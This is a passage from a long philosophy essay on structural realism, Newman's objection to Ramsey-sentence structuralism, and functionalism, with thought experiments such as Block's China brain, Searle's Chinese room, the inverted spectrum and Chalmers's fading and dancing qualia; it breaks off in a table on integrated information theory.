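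Epistemic structural realism holds that we can know only the structure of the unobservable world, whereas standard realists think we can know more. Worrall took the idea from Henri Poincaré, who wrote in 1905 that past theories had captured true relations between real objects that will always be hidden from us. Versions of the view differ on how much we can know. On the mildest, we can know the properties and relations of objects but not the individual objects themselves. On a stricter version, we can know only their relations to one another. Russell and Carnap held that science reveals only the logical features of those relations. If three people were ordered by height, someone with only this kind of knowledge would know that a relation puts them in order, but not that it has anything to do with height. Newman directed his objection at this last version.

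James Ladyman (1998), in "What Is Structural Realism?", argued that the epistemic version does not solve Worrall's problem. The Ramsey sentence of Fresnel's theory replaces the word "ether" with a variable, but it still implies that something fits everything the theory stated about the ether, and nothing does. Ladyman therefore proposed changing the account of what exists as well as the account of what we can know.

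### Can there be relations without things?

Ontic structural realism holds that structure is what fundamentally exists. Steven French has developed the view, and Ladyman and Don Ross defend a version in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). They count laws, symmetries and facts about what would happen in other circumstances as structure, as well as patterns in what actually happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth. Physicists still accept that explanation and its implications for how the Moon would behave in other conditions, although general relativity has replaced Newton's theory of gravity.

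Quantum physics provides another argument for the view. If two coins are each equally likely to be in the left or the right box, there are four possible arrangements, and the chance that both are in the left box is one in four. Two photons with two equally available states have only three arrangements, because swapping the photons does not produce a new one, and the chance that both are in the first state is one in three. French and Ladyman argue that physics leaves open whether such particles are individuals, and they conclude that a realist should therefore not treat individual objects as basic.

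Critics such as Stathis Psillos and Anjan Chakravartty object that relations need things to relate. For example, one person can be taller than another only if there are at least two people. Even Frigg and Votsis's definition begins with a set of objects.

Michael Esfeld and Vincent Lam reply that objects exist but have no nature apart from their relations to one another, so neither the objects nor the relations come first. A mathematical graph, which consists of points joined by lines, shows how this could work. Frigg and Votsis report that Hannes Leitgeb and Ladyman used graphs with unlabelled points to argue that two objects can be distinct even when no property or relation distinguishes them. A graph of two unconnected points is a simple example. Similarly, S1 and S3 in the four-state drinks machine occupy matching positions in the table but are still two states. Esfeld and Lam's reply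 answers the objection, but only by accepting objects again, although these lack the independent natures that ordinary objects are usually thought to have.

Ladyman and Ross reply that whatever stands in a relation may itself turn out to be a structure, and that there may be no bottom level of things. This is coherent, but physicists have not shown that there is no bottom level. French goes further and eliminates objects. In his view, physicists have to mention objects to write a structure down, but they need not believe in them. The objection is strongest against French, who still has to explain what a physical relation is if nothing stands in it, and how it differs from a mathematical one. Laws and facts about what would happen under different conditions are part of the answer, since a purely mathematical structure has no causes or effects, but French must then explain what those laws govern.

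### Functionalism and structural realism compared

Functionalists and structural realists can both use Ramsey sentences, which replace a term such as "pain" or "electron" with a variable. Both treat whatever fills that position as secondary.

Functionalists and structural realists usually keep different words in their Ramsey sentences. A functionalist removes only the mental terms, but Grover Maxwell's 1960s version of structural realism keeps only logical terms and words for what people can observe. Functionalists also count only causal relations, whereas structural realists count any relation the theory states. For instance, the refractive index of glass equals the ratio of two sines, neither of which causes the other.

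Functionalism is a doctrine about minds, whereas structural realism is about physics, or science as a whole. They also differ about the occupant of a position. Functionalists normally expect scientists to be able to discover the occupant, as the mechanic discovered the lever in the drinks machine. Epistemic structural realists hold that its nature will stay hidden, and the most radical ontic structural realists deny that there is any occupant. Artificial neural networks are like the drinks machine in this respect, because researchers can read every weight and activation. To compare two networks, they have to decide which of the visible differences matter.

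### Lewis's two conclusions

Lewis applied the same method to the mind and to physics. For the mind, it led him to identify pain with a neural state that fills pain's role and that physiologists could discover. But in "Ramseyan Humility" (2009), he argued that we can never know which fundamental properties fill the roles that physics describes.

Lewis imagined a complete and final theory of physics whose new names refer to fundamental properties. Its Ramsey sentence states that some properties fill the roles the theory describes, and it has the same observable consequences as the theory itself. Lewis also assumed that each fundamental property belongs to a category with at least one other member, and that different elements of reality can be freely recombined. It follows that in some possible world, two properties of the same category have exchanged roles and everything looks exactly as it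 does here. In an example from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, another quantity, "schmass", has taken the place of mass. No observation could show which world we live in. We can know that something fills the mass role, and call it "mass", but we can't know which property it is.

The new claim is that other properties could have filled the role that mass fills. This is consistent with Lewis's earlier demand that a theory should have only one realization, because mass may be the only property that fills the role in the actual world. The mechanic could see the lever without knowing the table, but nobody can identify a fundamental property except by what it does.

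Cei and French (2006), in *Looking for structure in all the wrong places*, ask whether multiple realizability can make precise the idea of natures hidden behind a known structure. The sentence "There is a bald man in the room with Juha" is true whether the man is Angelo or Joe. A Ramsey sentence likewise leaves open what fills its positions. But it is hard to see what the alternatives are in physics. Suppose that electrons and "smelectrons" both satisfy a theory. If the theory is provisional, later physicists may find a difference between them. If it is final, the two share all their theoretical properties, and nothing else seems to distinguish them. To maintain that they still differ, Lewis has to say that a property has an identity beyond everything it does, which philosophers call a quiddity.

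Cei and French conclude that the Ramsey sentence serves structural realists badly, whether they follow Carnap or Lewis. Carnap left open which realization a theoretical term names, so scientists can narrow the term's meaning as evidence comes in. But he confined a theory's factual content to what people can observe and treated the rest as a choice of language, which leaves nothing hidden for a realist to believe in. Lewis's version is realist, but he replaces only a few terms, so his sentences keep a lot of theoretical content that is not structural. His principle of free recombination also implies that the laws of nature are not necessary, which many structural realists would be reluctant to accept. The dilemma is serious for anyone who relies on Ramsey sentences, though Cei and French allow that there may be other ways to express the idea of hidden natures.

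### Why neither doctrine entails the other

A functionalist about pain can be a standard realist about physics. She can believe that physicists know what electrons are like in themselves and still hold that pain is whatever state has the right causes and effects. So functionalism does not entail structural realism.

Structural realism does not entail functionalism either. An identity theorist can hold that pain is one type of neural state, which an octopus with different nerves could not share, and also that we know only the structure of the particles in nerves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Peter Unger (1979) took our knowledge of the world to be purely structural but considered the felt qualities of experience to be non-structural parts of reality. Ontic structural realists cannot agree with Unger if they think that everything is structure, but they still need not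 be functionalists, because the structure that makes a state a pain might be the detailed arrangement of a human nervous system instead of the state's causal role.

The two doctrines come closest when someone extends functionalism from mental states to every property. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1980 that a property is nothing more than the causal powers it gives to things that have it. On this view, mass and schmass are the same property, and Lewis's argument for humility fails. Frank Jackson objected that if all properties are relational in this way, it is a mystery what stands in the causal relations. Ontic structural realists face the same problem. Functionalists about the mind avoid it if they apply their doctrine only to mental states, because the neurons, levers and fluid-filled cavities that realize those states can have natures of their own.

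## Does a purely structural description say anything about the world?

Bertrand Russell defended the strictest version of epistemic structural realism in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). When several people look at a table, their experiences fit together according to the laws of perspective. Russell thought this would be a strange coincidence unless there were events at the table that nobody perceives. He believed we can infer the structure of those events but not their qualities. If someone hears notes of different pitches, the causes of the notes presumably form a series, as the pitches do, but the listener cannot know what varies from one cause to the next. Newman (1928), in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, compared this kind of knowledge to what a blind man could learn about a picture from a description.

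Newman then objected that it amounts to much less. If we know only that some relation gives the unperceived world a certain structure, all we know about that world is how many things it contains.

### Building a relation by listing pairs

Take any four objects, such as a teaspoon, the Moon, a tulip and a bus ticket. Then draw four dots on a circle and join each dot to its two neighbours. Newman used this diagram for a group of four people, each of whom knows exactly two of the others. To give the four objects the same structure, we only have to list four pairs:

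- teaspoon and Moon
- Moon and tulip
- tulip and ticket
- ticket and teaspoon

Let R be the relation that holds between two objects exactly when their pair is on the list. If we match the dots, in order, with the teaspoon, the Moon, the tulip and the ticket, a line joins two dots exactly when R holds between their partners. The objects and the dots are therefore isomorphic.

The same objects also have the structure of a star, in which lines join one dot to each of the other three. The list for the star pairs the teaspoon with the Moon, the tulip and the ticket. Four objects make six pairs, and each pair is either on a list or off it, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible lists. Three of them give the circle and four give the star. Together the 64 lists cover every way of joining four dots with lines.

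The general proof works in the same way. Let D be a set with a relation S on it, and let X be any collection with as many members as D. Match the members of D and X one to one, and write φ(d) for the member of X matched with d. Let R hold between φ(d) and φ(e) exactly when S holds between d and e. X then has the same structure as D, whatever its members are. Learning that *acquaintance* gives four people a circular structure is informative, because they might have known one another in a different pattern. But *some relation or other* gives any four people that structure, so we learn only that there are four of them if we are told that such a relation exists.

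### The version for scientific theories

Worrall and Elie Zahar (2001) proposed that the structural content of a theory is its Ramsey sentence. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman (1985) had already argued that Newman's objection applies to such sentences. They claimed that if a theory is consistent and all its observational consequences are true, the truth of its Ramsey sentence follows from set theory alone, provided the right number of things exist.

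Ketland (2004), in *Empirical Adequacy and Ramsification*, gives an example. A realist about time might hold that the relation "before" orders instants just as "less than" orders the real numbers. If "instant" and "before" are both theoretical terms, the Ramsey version of this claim is that some things in the world, under some relation, have the same structure as the real numbers. The points along the edge of a table could make that true even if time came in separate steps.

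Another example shows what a Ramsey sentence does rule out. Suppose a theory states that a Geiger counter clicks in a given second exactly when an atom decays in that second, and that decays always occur at least five seconds apart. Its Ramsey sentence is:

There is a relation X such that the counter clicks in a given second exactly when something unobservable bears X to that second, and any two seconds to which something bears X are at least five seconds apart.

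If the counter clicks in seconds 3, 9 and 20, we can choose any electron in the Sun and pair it with each of those seconds. These pairs define a suitable X, so the sentence is true even if no atom decayed. But if the counter clicks in seconds 3 and 6, no relation is suitable, and the sentence is false however many electrons there are.

Ketland worked out the exact conditions. He divides the world into observable and unobservable things, and uses variables to replace both the theory's terms for relations among unobservable things and its terms for relations between unobservable and observable ones. A model of the theory is a collection of objects and relations that satisfies it. The Ramsey sentence is true if and only if the theory has a model that meets three conditions:

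- Its observable part is isomorphic to the observable part of the actual world.
- It contains as many unobservable things as there actually are.
- It is full, which means that every possible list of pairs, triples and so on counts as a relation.

If such a model exists, we can match its objects with the actual ones and transfer its relations to them, as with the teaspoon and the Moon.

Demopoulos and Friedman's condition, that every observational consequence of the theory be true, is therefore slightly too weak. Ketland's counterexample is a theory of arithmetic, with statements about numbers in place of observations. The theory implies no false statement about numbers. For a certain property, it implies that 0 lacks it, that 1 lacks it, and so on for every number, but also that something has it. Every model of the theory must therefore contain extra "numbers" beyond the ordinary ones. Ketland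 thinks a scientific counterexample would probably depend on whether there are infinitely many observable things.

As the Geiger counter shows, a Ramsey sentence keeps all of the theory's observable content and adds only a claim about how many things exist. Philosophers often report the result as showing that a Ramsey sentence is nothing more than the claim about number. Ketland (2013), in *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism*, quotes Worrall describing the objection this way and points out that the theorem contradicts this description. The result is still a problem for Worrall, who wanted a position between standard realism and van Fraassen's empiricism. Van Fraassen already accepts that successful theories fit everything observable, so a structural realist who believes only the Ramsey sentence differs from him only about the number of unobservable things.

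The Ramsey sentence that Fresnel's and Maxwell's theories share seemed much more informative than this because it kept the words "vibrates" and "energy" with their ordinary meanings. Newman's objection applies only if variables replace those words too.

### Can structural realists reply?

One reply is that a list of pairs is not a genuine relation. Newman called a relation "fictitious" if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, and he considered whether Russell could exclude such relations. But if we know one structure of four events, we can use their positions in it to name them, say a, α, β and γ. "Having names from different alphabets" is then a real relation, and it gives the events the structure of a star. Russell might have excluded this relation as trivial by admitting only important ones. Newman answered that nobody can compare the importance of relations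 while knowing only which things they hold between.

Later philosophers have appealed instead to natural relations, which mark real divisions in the world. The claim that some natural relation gives the world a particular structure could be false, so this reply avoids triviality. But a natural relation and an arbitrary list can have the same structure, so someone who knows that a relation is natural knows something about it besides its structure, even if she cannot tell which relation it is.

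Newman's own remedy was to specify the relation. He suggested that we might directly understand what it means for two unperceived events to be next to each other in space and time, which he called "causal proximity", and know the structure that this relation gives the world. Russell replied similarly, claiming direct acquaintance with some spatial and temporal relations. (Landini (2017), in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy*, argues that a crucial "not" is missing from the published text of Russell's letter to Newman, which would change how we understand his response.) Newman warned that this remedy has drawbacks. We learn about proximity from our own experiences and have to extend the idea to the insides of atoms. And if we can know one non-structural fact about the unperceived world directly, an opponent can ask why we can't know others.

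Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi (2006) proposed adding claims about what must happen, using phrases such as "it is physically necessary that". This excludes the list that pairs an electron with seconds 3, 9 and 20, because the counter might have clicked at other times. But it doesn't exclude an artificial relation X that an electron has to a second exactly when the counter clicks in that second. This X matches the clicks in every possible circumstance, so Melia and Saatsi also need a way to exclude relations like it.

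Smithson (2017), in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, sets two tests for any reply meant to preserve structural realism. It must not add claims of the kind that scientists have often abandoned, and it must not depend on the theoretical content that the Ramsey sentence was supposed to remove. He doubts that Melia and Saatsi's proposal passes either test. On the first, physicists once thought that Newton's law of gravitation necessarily applied to any two massive bodies, but it breaks down for extremely massive ones. Fresnel's equations also fail in very intense light. On the second, a physicist who says that an electron's spin is linked by law to the force on it in a magnetic field relies on her understanding of spin, and she could not have worked out that link from the Ramsey sentence alone.

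The first criticism is not decisive, because structural realists already accept that many equations survive only approximately and could say the same about laws. The second is harder to answer. Smithson himself recommends returning to the no-miracles argument. An arbitrary list of pairs would not explain why a theory's predictions succeed, so someone who infers structure from success has reason to believe in relations that do explain it. But this reply relies on the meaning of "explains", which a purely structural description does not supply.

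Structural realists can also keep more of the theory's vocabulary. Ketland replaces every term for a relation between observable and unobservable things, but he notes that his division splits ordinary scientific quantities such as length and location. We understand "part of" and "smaller than" when we talk about tables, and nothing obvious prevents us from using them for atoms. If the decaying things have to be small parts of the counter, an electron in the Sun no longer satisfies the sentence. This is a plausible account of what scientists know, but accepting it means abandoning Russell's claim, because someone who knows that counters have tiny parts knows more than structure.

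French and Ladyman avoid Ramsey sentences. They describe a theory as a family of mathematical models, and say that a good model is isomorphic to the world. Ketland replies that this can mean two things. It may mean that the model matches the physical world together with its actual physical relations, but then we need an independent way to specify those relations. Or it may mean that some relations or other among physical things match the model, which is trivial by Newman's argument. Ontic structural realists can choose the first meaning, since they believe that the world consists of physical relations. They must then say how these differ from mathematical relations, a problem that French already faced.

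The replies that avoid triviality all add something to the purely structural description. They are compatible with the milder view that scientists know more about how unobservable things are related than about what those things are like in themselves.

### Why functionalism is partly protected

This problem is less serious for functionalists. They never claimed that structure is all we know, and their Ramsey sentences keep the words for causes, inputs and outputs. If we replaced "produces" and "leads to" with variables in the Ramsey sentence for the drinks machine, it would be true of a brick that can be warm or cold, because we could define the relations by listing which coins go with which states and drinks. With the ordinary meanings of those words, the sentence would be true of the brick only if putting a nickel on it in one of its two states produced a drink.

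The protection is only partial, because functionalists must also limit what counts as a state. If any collection of physical conditions qualifies, however artificial, a related argument may show that almost anything carries out almost any computation. Anyone who extends the functionalist method to every term, including "causes", loses the protection entirely.

### Resemblances that a brain uses

Some philosophers and neuroscientists think that a group of brain states can represent things by sharing their structure, as a map shares the structure of a town. Newman's argument implies that any set of brain states has the same structure as countless other sets of the same size. Restricting the comparison to relations that neuroscientists can measure does not settle which set the brain states represent, because neurons ordered by firing rate have the same structure as the same number of people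 ordered by height. Putnam (1981) imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill but does not depict him.

Nicholas Shea therefore counts a shared structure as a representation only if the system exploits it, as do Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski. The relations between vehicles must make a systematic difference to what the system does next. A walker exploits a map's structure when she measures the gap between two dots to see which café is closer, but not when she uses the map only as a list of street names. The binary calculator does not exploit the distances between its codes, because they have no effect on any total.

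This condition excludes arbitrary lists, since whether two neural states are on a list makes no difference to the brain. Like functionalism, it avoids Newman's objection by keeping causal words. It can also exclude resemblances that look important. Shea does not count the honeybee's dance as structural representation, even though more waggles mean that the nectar is further away, because each bee responds to one dance at a time. Bees don't compare two dances to work out how far apart two nectar sources are.

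Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, apply the condition to conscious experience. Neurophenomenal structuralists hold that what makes an experience one of blue is its relations to other experiences, such as being more similar to purple than to orange, and that relations among brain states mirror these. Experimenters measure the relations among experiences by asking people which of two colours is more similar to a third, then converting many answers into distances, with similar colours close together. Arranged by these distances, hues form a ring, although the wavelengths of light form a line.

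Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger (2009) compared the colour ring with patterns of activity in several areas of the visual cortex, and found the best match in an area called V4. Some structuralists treat a good match as evidence that an area's activity constitutes the content of colour experience. Paßler and Doerig reply that researchers may be able to read off a structure that the brain does not use. Suppose that the areas receiving signals from V4 respond only to the strongest signal. Orange would then be as different from red as it is from blue, and the ring in V4 would have no effect on anyone's judgements of similarity. Some vision scientists have proposed a read-out of this kind.

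Paßler and Doerig's argument depends on how researchers measure experience. If people's reports reveal the structure of their experiences, and brain states mirror that structure, the relations among those brain states must help to shape the reports. Paßler and Doerig use this to rule out the physical layout of neurons as the relevant structure, because moving a neuron without changing its connections would not change any later processing.

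They also reject integrated information theory's account of experience, in which the structure of an experience mirrors the whole pattern of possible causes and effects in the brain, including those of inactive neurons. Disabling a neuron that is already silent changes this pattern without changing current processing or what the person reports. But this shows only that reports could not reveal such a difference in experience. A functionalist also has reason to be cautious, because the silent neuron might have fired in response to a different colour, so disabling it can change a state's causal role even if nothing changes at that moment.

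Even a structure that the brain uses does not by itself determine what is represented. Colour experiences vary from red to green and from blue to yellow, while emotions vary from unpleasant to pleasant and from calm to aroused. Two groups of neurons, one representing colour and the other emotion, could therefore have the same two-dimensional structure. Paßler and Doerig argue that the difference in content comes from the groups' connections to the rest of the brain, and that the two groups could in principle exchange roles if someone reconnected them. A structuralist who studies only one brain area would miss this difference.

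### Which structures belong to experience?

Newman's objection also applies to claims about the structure of experience itself. *The Newman Problem of Consciousness Science* (Kleiner, 2024) considers statements of the form "the structure of conscious experience is E". Researchers usually count such a statement as true if the items in E are features of experience and the relation that E specifies exists. The relation always exists if there are enough items. For a human subject, researchers can add that they mean the similarity of these particular colours. They cannot do this for a bat, or for any system that doesn't share our language. Integrated information theory is supposed to apply to such systems, but it assigns them a mathematical structure without specifying which relation among their experiences the structure describes. On the usual reading, the theory's structural claim about them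 therefore constrains only the number of items.

*What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (Kleiner and Ludwig, 2023) shows that the usual standard rules out little. A topology, for example, is a choice of which groups of items count as special, subject to a few rules. We could count every group of colour experiences as special, or only four: the reds, the non-reds, all the colours, and the group with no members. These choices are incompatible, but both satisfy the rules, and we can make either without knowing anything about colour experience.

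Kleiner and Ludwig propose a stricter standard that uses variations, meaning changes from one experience to another. A relation belongs to experience only if some feature of experience disappears whenever a variation breaks the relation and remains whenever a variation preserves it. Suppose someone sees an orange chip and a blue chip beside a purple one, and experiences the orange as less similar to the purple than the blue is. If the orange chip turns yellow, the order of similarity stays the same, and so does the experience of it. If the orange chip turns violet instead, both change. Relative similarity therefore meets the standard.

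Kleiner and Ludwig argue that the numerical distances in a chart of colours are useful for describing experience but are not part of it. They say nobody experiences two colours as a specific number of units apart, and a chart with every distance doubled would describe the same experiences equally well. They are relying on introspection here, and someone who thinks she can see that one difference in colour is exactly twice another would disagree.

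Kleiner argues that a standard of this kind also answers Newman, because a list of pairs can't create a new feature of experience. David Chalmers had concluded from Newman's problem that any structural description needs some ingredient beyond logic. Kleiner disputes this, since his standard requires only that a suitable feature exist and does not specify which one. But the standard still refers to features of experience and to the ways experience can change, and neither is a purely logical notion, so Kleiner relies on experience much as functionalists rely on causation.

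He also identifies a limit to his version of the test, which asks whether a feature survives every change that preserves the relation. If experiences of three shades of grey are ordered from dark to light, the only change that preserves the order is to leave every shade where it is, and every feature survives that. The same is true of an arbitrary order that puts the middle grey first, so rearranging the greys cannot show which of the two orders belongs to experience.

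## Can two systems share every causal role and still differ in mind?

If causal roles define mental states, two systems whose inner states fill the same roles must have the same mental states. Critics of functionalism have therefore looked for pairs of systems that match in this way, but in which one has no mind or has different qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red. A pair counts against functionalism only if the inner states of both systems fill the same roles, because functionalists already accept that two systems with the same outputs can differ in mind.

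### The population of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block imagined that the Chinese government recruits a billion people to run a human mind for an hour. Each person has a two-way radio linked to an artificial body, and satellites display a symbol for the system's current state to the whole country. Each person also has one simple task, which is to press a certain button when a certain symbol is on display and a certain input arrives from the body. The button sends an output to the body and changes the symbol. Together the people carry out the machine table of Block's own mind. His argument runs:

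- If functionalism is true, any system with a person's functional organization feels what that person feels.
- The population has Block's functional organization.
- The population as a whole feels nothing, although each of its members does.
- Therefore functionalism is false.

The second premise depends on the level of description. The population goes through the same total states as Block, but nothing in it has to correspond to his pain as distinct from his hunger. A functionalist who defines pain by a Ramsey sentence can therefore deny that the population has a state in the pain role. Block could answer by having each person do the work of a single neuron, so that the inner roles match in detail. That would take about ten times as many people as are now alive, but the difficulty is only practical.

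The third premise rests on intuition. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it seems just as strange for a mass of 10¹¹ neurons to produce experience, and yet it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Dennett blamed the intuition on prejudice against creatures with unfamiliar shapes and slow reactions, and William Lycan blamed it on prejudice against those whose parts lie far apart. Either prejudice could explain the intuition even if it is false. This is the best reply to Block, but it shows only that the intuition is weak evidence, not that the population feels anything.

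Sydney Shoemaker argued that a state without feeling could not fill the whole causal role of pain. If it could, it would produce the belief "I am in pain" just as real pain does, so nobody could be sure that her own pains had any feeling. Shoemaker found this scepticism untenable. Block disagreed, and a critic can reply that someone in pain has the feeling itself as evidence, which a counterpart in the unfeeling state lacks. Block also suggested that a state such as pain might have two components, a functional state and a felt quality, and that the felt quality might be a physical and chemical state of the brain.

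### The Chinese room

John Searle's "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) concerns understanding instead of feeling. A man who knows only English sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The book tells him, in English, which Chinese characters to write in response to which others, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued:

- The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for answering questions in Chinese.
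- The man does not understand Chinese.
- Therefore running such a program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the book and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outdoors. He would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. But Searle's answer assumes that whatever is true of the man is true of every system he contains. If someone asks him in English what the last question was about, he has no idea, yet the same question in Chinese gets a sensible answer. Two sets of states in one head that are cut off from each other could belong to two minds. The systems reply blocks Searle's inference, but it gives no independent reason to believe that a second mind exists.

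Defenders of the robot reply concede that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, so they add cameras and arms to give the character for "tea" causal links to tea. Searle objected that the man would only receive more characters, without knowing that some came from a camera. The systems reply applies to this objection too. Functionalists also have a reason to welcome the robot, because they define mental states partly by their links to perception and action, and the man in the room lacks those links.

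Whether Searle's Chinese room shares a Chinese speaker's inner causal roles depends on the rule book, which Searle left unspecified. A book that listed an answer for every possible conversation would match the speaker only in inputs and outputs. Searle also imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes, with one valve for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. That version shares the inner roles, so functionalists have to say that the pipes, or the man and the pipes together, understand Chinese.

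### The inverted spectrum

Suppose that tomatoes give Anna the experience that grass gives Ben, and grass gives her the experience that tomatoes give him. Both learned to call tomatoes "red", and both stop at red lights. The argument from the inverted spectrum is:

- Anna's and Ben's states could fill exactly the same causal roles.
- Their experiences of colour would nevertheless differ.
- Therefore causal roles do not determine what an experience is like.

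A swap of colours would go unnoticed only if it preserved every relation of similarity. If red and green changed places while orange stayed the same, Anna would see an orange as unlike a tomato, and would say so. The swap has to rearrange the colours as a whole and keep the distances between them. If the hues form an evenly spaced ring with red, yellow, green and blue at its quarter points, two swaps could do this. A reflection exchanges red with green and leaves yellow and blue in place, while a half-turn also exchanges yellow with blue.

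Human colour experience is less regular than such a ring. C. L. Hardin pointed out in *Color for Philosophers* (1988) that people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow. After a half-turn, purples would look yellowish green to Anna, and because there are fewer distinguishable yellowish greens, she would fail to distinguish some purples that Ben can tell apart. Dark yellow also looks brown, which most people treat as a different colour, whereas dark blue still looks blue. If yellow and blue were swapped for Anna, navy cloth would look brown to her, and she would not group it with sky-blue cloth as Ben does.

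The reflection that exchanges red and green is harder to rule out. Pale red looks pink, whereas pale green still looks green, and the two colours have different links to emotion, but these differences are smaller. Martine Nida-Rümelin (1996) argued that the science of colour vision leaves room for people with red and green exchanged. In one type of inherited colour blindness, the cones in the eye that normally respond best to long wavelengths contain the medium-wavelength pigment, and in another type the reverse happens. A man who inherited both would have the two pigments exchanged. If the nerves behind his cones were like everyone else's, he might see green where others see red. The case is hypothetical, and it assumes the nerves do not adapt.

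The asymmetries in colour vision are the best reply to the inverted spectrum argument for human beings, because swapping colour experiences would change people's judgements and therefore causal roles. But the asymmetries are accidents of human vision, and creatures with a perfectly symmetrical range of colours seem possible. For those creatures, a functionalist has to insist that the rest of the causal role, such as being the state that tomatoes cause, settles how a colour looks, which someone who finds the inverted spectrum plausible will deny.

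### Replacing neurons one at a time

Chalmers tried to resolve this conflict between intuitions. He describes a system's functional organization by listing its components, the possible states of each, and how each component's next state depends on the others and on the inputs. He chooses a level of detail fine enough to fix everything the system is disposed to do, such as the level of single neurons. The systems he compares therefore share inner causal roles by stipulation. His principle of organizational invariance states that any system with the same fine-grained organization as a conscious one has the same experiences.

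The principle concerns what the laws of nature allow. Chalmers accepts that a functional copy without experience may be logically possible, and this might refute a functionalist who *defines* experience by its role. He argues that no such copy could exist in the actual world. His first argument, about fading qualia, assumes the opposite and draws out the consequences:

1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a conscious person has the same organization but no experience.
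2. Surgeons could then turn the person into the copy in small steps, each time replacing a neuron with a chip that responds to every signal as the neuron did. The organization would stay the same throughout.
3. Somewhere along the series, experience would have to disappear suddenly or fade out.
4. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron would extinguish a rich field of experience. No known fundamental law contains a jump like this.
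5. If it faded, there would be someone halfway, whom Chalmers calls Joe. At a basketball game Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and complains about the noise, but he experiences only pale pink and a distant rumble. He is rational and attentive, and wrong about almost everything he is experiencing.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so the silicon copy is probably conscious.

Searle accepted that experience might fade, but denied that the patient would be mistaken about it. He imagined a patient who realises that he is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice report a red object. Chalmers replied that nothing in the patient's brain could be this new belief, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they did before and the chips are, in effect, doing what the neurons they replaced did.

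Other critics argue that Joe could be mistaken about his own experiences. Some patients with brain damage are blind but insist that they can see (Anton syndrome). Chalmers answers that these patients have impaired reasoning, whereas Joe's mind works as well as anyone's. Block (2023) objected that this begs the question. If Joe's introspection gets his experiences wrong, it is malfunctioning, and only someone who already judges malfunction by functional organization would call it healthy. This is a fair criticism of step 5, although Joe's condition would still be very odd.

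Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, rejects step 3. Suppose admirers of a bronze statue of Aristotle replace it with gold, one speck at a time. At some stage it becomes indefinite whether the pedestal holds a bronze of Aristotle, but it never holds a bronze of anyone else. If experience is a pattern of *brain* activity, it may similarly become indefinite whether Joe has the original vivid experience, though he definitely has no fainter one. Joe would then never be definitely both conscious and mistaken about his experience.

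Mogensen's reply faces a problem if surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. We would then expect Joe to lose his sight but keep his hearing, and he would again be wrong about his experience. To avoid this, Mogensen assumes that no part of the brain's activity produces an experience except as part of a larger whole. He also has to accept borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to imagine. In support of such cases, he points out that consciousness presumably evolved in small steps.

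Sebastián and Martínez (2024) attack step 4. By Mogensen's account, they suppose that the vividness of experience, H, changes at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L depends on how many neurons are active. When L is just above −0.25, H can stay steady at about 0.7. When L falls slightly below −0.25, the only steady value is 0, so losing very few neurons makes experience collapse. Mogensen objects that they give no reason to think vividness obeys this equation, and that H still passes through every value between 0.7 and 0 on its way down.

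The fading qualia argument does not rule out inverted experience, since a person halfway between seeing red and seeing blue need not be wrong about how vivid or varied his experiences are. Chalmers therefore added the dancing qualia argument. Suppose a person sees red where his silicon copy sees blue, and surgeons replace his brain with silicon a tenth at a time. At least two neighbouring stages must differ noticeably in experience, because ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue. At the earlier of these two stages, the surgeons install the next stage's silicon circuit as a spare, with a switch that transfers control between it and the person's own circuit. Each flip of the switch changes his experience enough to be noticeable, but his functional organization stays the same, so he does not notice the change.

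Chalmers relies on the premise that a rational person who is paying attention can notice a large change in his experience. Someone who thinks that experience depends on the material of the brain can reject this premise. Noticing has a causal role, and the surgeons designed the circuit to preserve every causal role, so such a critic would expect the person to report no change. Chalmers warns that the critic then can't be sure that ordinary experience is stable, since the molecules in a brain change constantly and everyone's experiences might be changing all the time without anyone noticing. He once thought this the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen reports that he now prefers the one about fading.

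The fading argument also applies to Block's and Searle's cases. Tiny people could replace neurons one by one until the brain resembled Block's population of China. They could then take on each other's tasks, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person did all the work, much as in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers concludes that this system would also have experiences, although the person doing the work would not share them. The argument requires copies that preserve the organization exactly. If only living cells can do what neurons do, as Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao have suggested, the principle may be true but have no implications for silicon.

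### Three coin counters

Giulio Tononi and others developed integrated information theory, which ties experience to the causes and effects among a system's physical parts. Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, start from properties they think every experience has. One is unity, whose physical counterpart they measure with a quantity called φ (phi). They consider every way of cutting the connections between parts of a system, and calculate how much each cut weakens the system's power to determine its own previous and next states. The cut that weakens this power least, after an adjustment for the cut's size, gives the value of φ. If some cut makes no difference, φ is zero and the system has no unified experience. A second quantity, Φ, is the sum of the φ values of all the causes and effects that groups of parts have within the system, and of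 the overlaps among them. According to the theory, Φ is the amount of experience, and the pattern of causes and effects is its quality.

Albantakis and colleagues apply these measures to three versions of a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each version has three units that are either on or off, which gives 2³ = 8 combined states, one for each count from 0 to 7. All three versions cycle through the eight states and open the gate at the same point. They differ in which combination of units stands for which count, and so in how the units affect one another.

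| System | φ | Φ | Predicted experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 21.01 | one, relatively rich |
| Second | 2 | 3.64 | one, much simpler |
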